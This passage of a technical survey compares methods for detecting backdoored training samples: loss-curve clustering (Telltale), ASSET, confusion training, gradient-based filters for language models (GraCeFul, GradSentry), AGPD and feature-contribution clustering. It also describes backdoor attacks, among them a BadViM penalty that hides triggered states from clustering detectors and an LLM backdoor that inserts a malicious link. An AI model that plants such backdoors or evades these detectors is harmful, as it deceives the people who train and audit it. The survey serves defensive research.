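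Their attack avoids this by spreading a faint pattern over the whole image. Suppose A_i is always 0.9. A trigger of strength 1 on a single patch, 50 patches before the end, contributes about 0.005 to the final state, while a trigger of strength 0.1 on every patch contributes a total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, about 200 times as much. A defender who clusters final states would therefore be more likely to detect a faint pattern than a visible patch, much as some subtle distortions reach a vision transformer's [CLS] token earlier than stickers do.

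BadViM also trains the model to hide the trace by adding a penalty ‖g(x_p) − h_target‖², where g(x_p) is the final state for a triggered image and h_target is the average final state of clean images in the target class. If training brings this penalty close to zero, the final states of triggered images lie in the middle of the clean ones, and no method that clusters final states could isolate them. The attack succeeded on 99.8% of triggered CIFAR-10 images in Vision Mamba, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. Adding the penalty requires control of training, not just the ability to add samples to a dataset, and an attacker with that control can also withhold the poisoned data. Wu and Zhang found that the attack still worked after patch removal, patch shuffling and JPEG compression, but they did not test it against a clustering detector.

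Other studies differ on how vulnerable these models are. *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that the state-space mechanism makes a model more susceptible to triggers than a similar model without it, and about as robust as a vision transformer. *BadScan* (2024) finds that VMamba, another image model of this type, generally resists existing attacks. The paper's own attack changes the architecture so that the model scans the image differently when it detects the trigger. The backdoor survives retraining from scratch and needs no poisoned samples, so searching the training data could not reveal it.

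*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) shows that a short piece of text can irreversibly overwrite the hidden state of Mamba, a state-space model, and make it lose information from earlier in the input. This happens in models without a backdoor, but it suggests that a final state may contain no trace of a trigger that the model processed earlier. The size of the activations in a narrow band of blocks correlated almost perfectly with the failures, so a defender might learn more from those blocks while the model processes the input than from the final state.

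There appear to be no published tests of Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SCAn, Beatrix or CCA-UD on a state-space model, although the field is young and some may exist. The missing experiment on LSTMs is simple. An LSTM that classifies film reviews has labels, a final state of fixed length and a classifier head, so CCA-UD could run on it with one small change. Hidden states lie between −1 and 1, so the defender would limit the altered vector to that range instead of applying ReLU. Repeating Chen and colleagues' film-review experiment with an LSTM in place of the convolutional network would show how much the results depend on the architecture.

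## Clustering loss curves, gradients and feature contributions instead of activations

A defender who clusters activations has to choose a layer, and often also a token, a timestep or a hidden state. The defender can avoid these choices by clustering samples by quantities that transformers, recurrent networks and diffusion models all produce in training, such as the loss or the gradient. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly.

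### From loss curves to clusters

Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, presented a detector called Telltale at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They designed it for companies that collect training data from many contributors and have no trusted samples for comparison. It works in five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data as usual and record every sample's loss in each epoch.
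2. Discard the part of each curve before the validation loss levels off. In a run of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, this left epochs 93 to 120.
3. Compress the remaining curve with the encoder half of an LSTM autoencoder.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves, and keep the amplitude and phase of each wave.
5. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, using a radius of 5 and a minimum of four points. A clean dataset should form a single cluster, so samples outside the main cluster are suspicious.

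A simpler rule, such as flagging samples with a low loss, would not work for every attack. Poisoned samples had lower losses than clean ones when a patch trigger worked on all classes, but their losses were often higher when it worked on only one source class, and always higher with the clean-label attack Narcissus. The differences were clearest late in training, and using the full loss curve instead of only the last part reduced detection of the ordinary patch from 99.90% to 90.21%.

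The Fourier transform can help because its amplitudes do not depend on when a fluctuation occurs. The curves (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) lie a distance of 2 apart, but both have the amplitudes (2, 0, 2, 0). Without the split into amplitude and phase, the transform would only multiply all distances by the same factor. However, Telltale applies the transform to the encoder's output, and the entries of that output need not follow the order of the epochs, so this explanation may not hold there. Leaving out the transform reduced detection to 83.30% and raised the false positive rate to 40.10%. Part of this decline may come from the DBSCAN radius, because the transform also enlarges distances and Gao and colleagues do not report adjusting the radius.

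### Results on images, sound, text and ages

The table shows a selection of the results.

| Data | Network | Poisoned share | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | ResNet18 | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, image warp | ResNet18 | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | ResNet18 | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10, one source class | VGG16 | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
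| ImageNet-1K, one source class | ResNet18 | 1% | 98.65% | 0.75% |
| Spoken commands | Two-layer convolutional network | 3% | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits | AudioNet | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | Text CNN | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Questions in six classes | Two-layer LSTM | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Age estimation from faces | ResNeXt50 | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

Gao and colleagues state that Telltale found at least 95.52% of the poisoned samples in all their evaluations, with a false positive rate of at most 0.61%. Several of their results fall outside these limits, including those for spoken digits, the LSTM and ImageNet-1K. On an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was 1.24%.

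The LSTM experiment is a rare test of clustering on a recurrent classifier. The trigger was the word "Do" at the start of a question, and about 55 of the 5,500 training questions were poisoned. The defender did not have to decide which hidden state would still contain a trace of the trigger. The experiment did not include an activation-based detector on the same LSTM, so it does not show whether hidden states would have worked as well. None of the networks was a transformer.

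The Narcissus attack poisoned only 25 of 50,000 images. Telltale caught 24 of them but also flagged about 300 clean ones, so roughly one in 14 flagged images was poisoned. This is still a good result for so few poisoned images, and removing 300 clean images would hardly affect training.

Many of the poisoned samples that Telltale missed seem not to have contributed to the backdoor. It missed 67 images with the warp trigger, and the trained model assigned 40 of those to classes other than the target.

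### Comparison with ASSET and confusion training

Two detectors from 2023 also use the loss, but they change the training procedure to separate the groups. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) starts from a small set of clean samples, which need no labels. It minimises a loss on this set while maximising the same loss on the whole suspect dataset. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean samples, while poisoned samples are affected mainly by the maximisation and end with a high loss. If there is little poison, the maximisation can overwhelm the minimisation, so an inner version of the procedure selects the most suspicious samples and the outer one maximises the loss only on those.

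Confusion training (CT) combines the suspect data with clean samples that have random labels. The random labels stop the model from learning the real classes, but it can still learn the link between the trigger and the target label. Samples whose labels it predicts correctly are therefore suspicious. CT needs a labelled clean set of at least 2,000 samples.

Gao and colleagues compared the three detectors on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, as percentages.

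| Dataset | ASSET | CT | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 90.72 / 1.46 | 12.00 / 8.31 | 95.52 / 0.61 |
| One source class | 73.38 / 37.52 | 96.80 / 2.35 | 97.55 / 0.45 |
| Attack designed to reduce latent separability | 65.34 / 24.61 | 93.45 / 4.90 | 95.33 / 1.97 |
| No poison | – / 37.02 | – / 6.59 | – / 1.24 |

Telltale has the best figures in every row and uses no clean reference set. But its developers chose the tests, and they expected CT or ASSET to miss the first two attacks. The last row matters most in practice because most datasets are clean. ASSET assumes some poison is present and would discard about 18,500 harmless images.

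ASSET's performance also appears to depend on the network. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, tested it on PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of ResNet18. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, it found an average of 20.25% of the poisoned samples and flagged 34.58% of the clean ones, worse than random selection. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the change of network contributed. A method that relies only on the loss can therefore need retuning for each architecture.

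### Beyond classification

Earlier studies had already tested methods for finding poisoned training samples outside classification, although Gao and colleagues claim that Telltale is the only known one. The ASSET experiments include contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without labels, and masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image and are usually vision transformers. ASSET's average detection rate in this setting was 69.3 percentage points above that of the best earlier method adapted to it. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi applied Spectral Signatures to models that generate function names. Telltale may be the first such method tested on regression, the prediction of a continuous number.

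The regression test shows that clustering loss curves does not require classes. Telltale found all of the test's poisoned faces, about 41 in total, each labelled with an age of 50. The experiments do not cover training generative models, which raises further problems.

In a diffusion model, the loss depends on the timestep and the noise, just as the activations do. If the loss is about 0.01 at a very noisy timestep and 0.5 at an almost clean one, a sample's loss curve would mostly reflect which timesteps were drawn during training. The defender would again have to use the same timesteps and noise for every sample.

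A language model usually sees most of its pre-training text only once, so each document has one loss instead of a curve. Fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs, so its loss curves have only a few points. To get as many points as Telltale kept on CIFAR-10, the defender could save the model 28 times during training and calculate every sample's loss at each checkpoint. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so this would add as much computation as about nine extra epochs. For pre-training data, that would be far more computation than the training itself.

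### Gradients of a language model

A gradient provides a fixed-length description of a text without any repeated passes. Consider the output matrix of a language model, which turns each hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a response of m tokens, the gradient of the average loss with respect to this matrix is

G = (1/m) Σ (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ.

Here h_t is the hidden state before token t, p_t lists the predicted probabilities of all tokens, and e_t is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. G has the same shape regardless of response length, and each entry always corresponds to the same weight.

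Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, cluster these gradients with a method called GraCeFul. They apply a cosine transform, similar to the Fourier transform, and keep the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the entries. PCA reduces the result to 32 numbers. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, then divides the samples into two clusters, and the method discards the smaller one.

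GraCeFul was tested on question answering with Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The backdoor made the model follow the correct answer with an invitation to click a malicious link. On one dataset of 5,000 questions, 500 of them poisoned, GraCeFul found every poisoned sample with no false positives for each of three triggers. CUBE, which clusters the last hidden states after an epoch of training, also found every poisoned sample. With rare words as the trigger, however, its F1 score of 39.1% implies that it also flagged about 1,560 of the 4,500 clean samples.

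On a second dataset, WebQA, GraCeFul missed about 11% to 13% of the poisoned samples with Llama-2-7B, but the model fine-tuned on the remaining data never produced the malicious sentence. When GraCeFul used gradients from the first layer instead of the output matrix, attacks still succeeded on 60% to 99% of triggered questions after filtering.

GraCeFul computes its gradients before fine-tuning, when the model has not yet learned the backdoor, so the separation must come from the samples themselves. The most likely source is the repeated malicious sentence. The correct answers average about five tokens, so this sentence probably makes up most of each poisoned response and adds similar terms to the gradients of all poisoned samples. A search for repeated phrases might have found the same samples. Testing the method on a backdoor whose output varies would show how much the gradients add beyond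 such a search.

Discarding the smaller cluster is also risky on clean data. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN in Telltale with hierarchical clustering into two groups, the modified version flagged 42.84% of an unpoisoned dataset. Wu and colleagues do not report this test for GraCeFul.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid comparing samples with each other. They calculate the 16 largest singular values of part of each gradient, which measure its strength in different directions, and divide them by their sum to get shares p_j. The score is

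H = −Σ p_j log p_j / log 16.

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned samples scored higher than clean ones, and the detector places its threshold in the valley between the two peaks of the score distribution. Across four datasets and four triggers, it found every poisoned sample and reduced the attack success rate to zero. On WebQA, its F1 scores were about 70% to 73%, which corresponds to flagging about 8% to 10% of the clean samples.

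Zhao and colleagues suggest that poisoned samples score higher because the model has to answer the question and learn the backdoor at once. Response length is a simpler explanation. If the loss covers only the response, as is common in fine-tuning, G is a sum of one term per response token, so a response of m tokens gives at most m non-zero singular values. A response of five tokens then cannot score above log 5 / log 16 = 0.58, while one of 15 tokens can reach 0.98. The method's fallback threshold of 0.7 lies between these values. The malicious sentence makes short answers much longer, so the detector may partly be measuring length. If so, it might flag many clean samples in a dataset with long answers.

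### Gradients of an image classifier

Yuan and colleagues' detector, AGPD, uses a different gradient, which measures how the score of a sample's label would change if the activations at one layer changed. Averaging this gradient over all positions in the image gives one number per channel. AGPD compares the direction of each sample's gradient with that of a known clean sample of the same class. These directions vary more in a poisoned class than in clean classes, and AGPD gradually removes the samples whose gradients point furthest from the clean sample's.

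On PreAct-ResNet18, AGPD found an average of 96.66% of the poisoned samples across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. SCAn found 72.82% and Activation Clustering found 6.57%. Gradients also separated the groups better than activations. For BadNets, the highest silhouette score at any layer was 0.664 with gradients and 0.529 with activations.

Activation Clustering's result probably reflects the poisoning ratio more than the features. Most of these attacks poisoned 10% of the dataset, which was about half of the target class. When Yuan and colleagues spread the same amount of poisoned data over five target classes, it made up about 17% of each, and Activation Clustering found 86.88% of it. SCAn found none in those tests because it assumes that most classes are clean, and half were contaminated.

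A defender who clusters activation gradients in a vision transformer would still have to choose a layer and token. The class score is a linear function of only the final normalised [CLS] vector, so its gradient with respect to that vector is the same for every image with the same label, and its gradient with respect to the final patch tokens is zero. The defender would need to use an earlier layer, where the trigger may have affected only some of the tokens.

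### Contributions of input features

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, describe each sample by how much every input feature contributed to the prediction. Because ReLU only passes values on or sets them to zero, the network acts as a linear function for any one input, and the contribution of feature j to sample i is

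φ_ij = β_ij x_ij,

where x_ij is the feature's value and β_ij its slope. If a feature has the value 66 and a slope of 0.1, it adds 6.6 to the score before the final output function.

The method compresses the contributions with kernel PCA, a non-linear form of PCA, and groups them with HDBSCAN, a version of DBSCAN that can find clusters of different densities. It then compares each cluster's average contributions with those of the largest cluster. An analyst inspects the features that differ most and decides whether they indicate a backdoor, because the method cannot distinguish a planted trigger from an accidental correlation.

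The experiments used about 1.9 million records of simulated network traffic with 121 features each. A classifier with three hidden layers was trained to distinguish attacks from harmless traffic. The trigger set the maximum time-to-live, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, to 66. One per cent of the records contained the trigger, and the attacks among them were labelled "harmless". Among records classified as harmless, one cluster consisted of 3,233 records, all with the trigger. The main cluster contained only three triggered records. When the trigger also set the minimum time-to-live to 61, the main cluster contained 430 of the 3,573 triggered records in the two clusters, or about 12%.

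This was an easy test, because the value 66 did not occur in the original data and a simple count of the values would have revealed it. Høyheim and colleagues used one dataset and did not compare their method with other detectors. The method would also be hard to extend to images or text. In a table, feature 12 always has the same meaning, whereas a trigger word can appear anywhere in a sentence. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 input values, about as many as the joined token vector of ViT-B/16. Transformers also use functions that are not piecewise linear, so their outputs do not split exactly into contributions of this kind.

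### What each method requires

| Detector | Numbers stored per sample | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Telltale | One loss per epoch | A full training run on the suspect data |
| AGPD | One per channel at each layer examined | A trained model and at least one clean sample per class |
| GraCeFul | About two million before PCA | The model's weights |
| GradSentry | One score | The model's weights |
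| Feature contributions | One per input feature | A trained ReLU network and an analyst |

The losses of 50,000 images over 120 epochs take about 24 megabytes at four bytes per number. The output matrix of Llama-2-7B has 131 million entries, so even the 1/64 that GraCeFul keeps would need about 41 gigabytes for 5,000 samples. But GraCeFul and GradSentry avoid a training run. GraCeFul took 40 minutes to filter one dataset, while fine-tuning the model without a defence took 252 minutes.

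Telltale does not need labels or a classifier head, two of the five conditions for clustering activations, but the loss curves of poisoned and clean samples still have to differ. An attacker could try to make them similar. Gao and colleagues tested an attack designed to disguise the activations of poisoned samples, and Telltale found 95.33% of those samples. But the attack was not designed to disguise loss curves, so the result does not show how Telltale would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.
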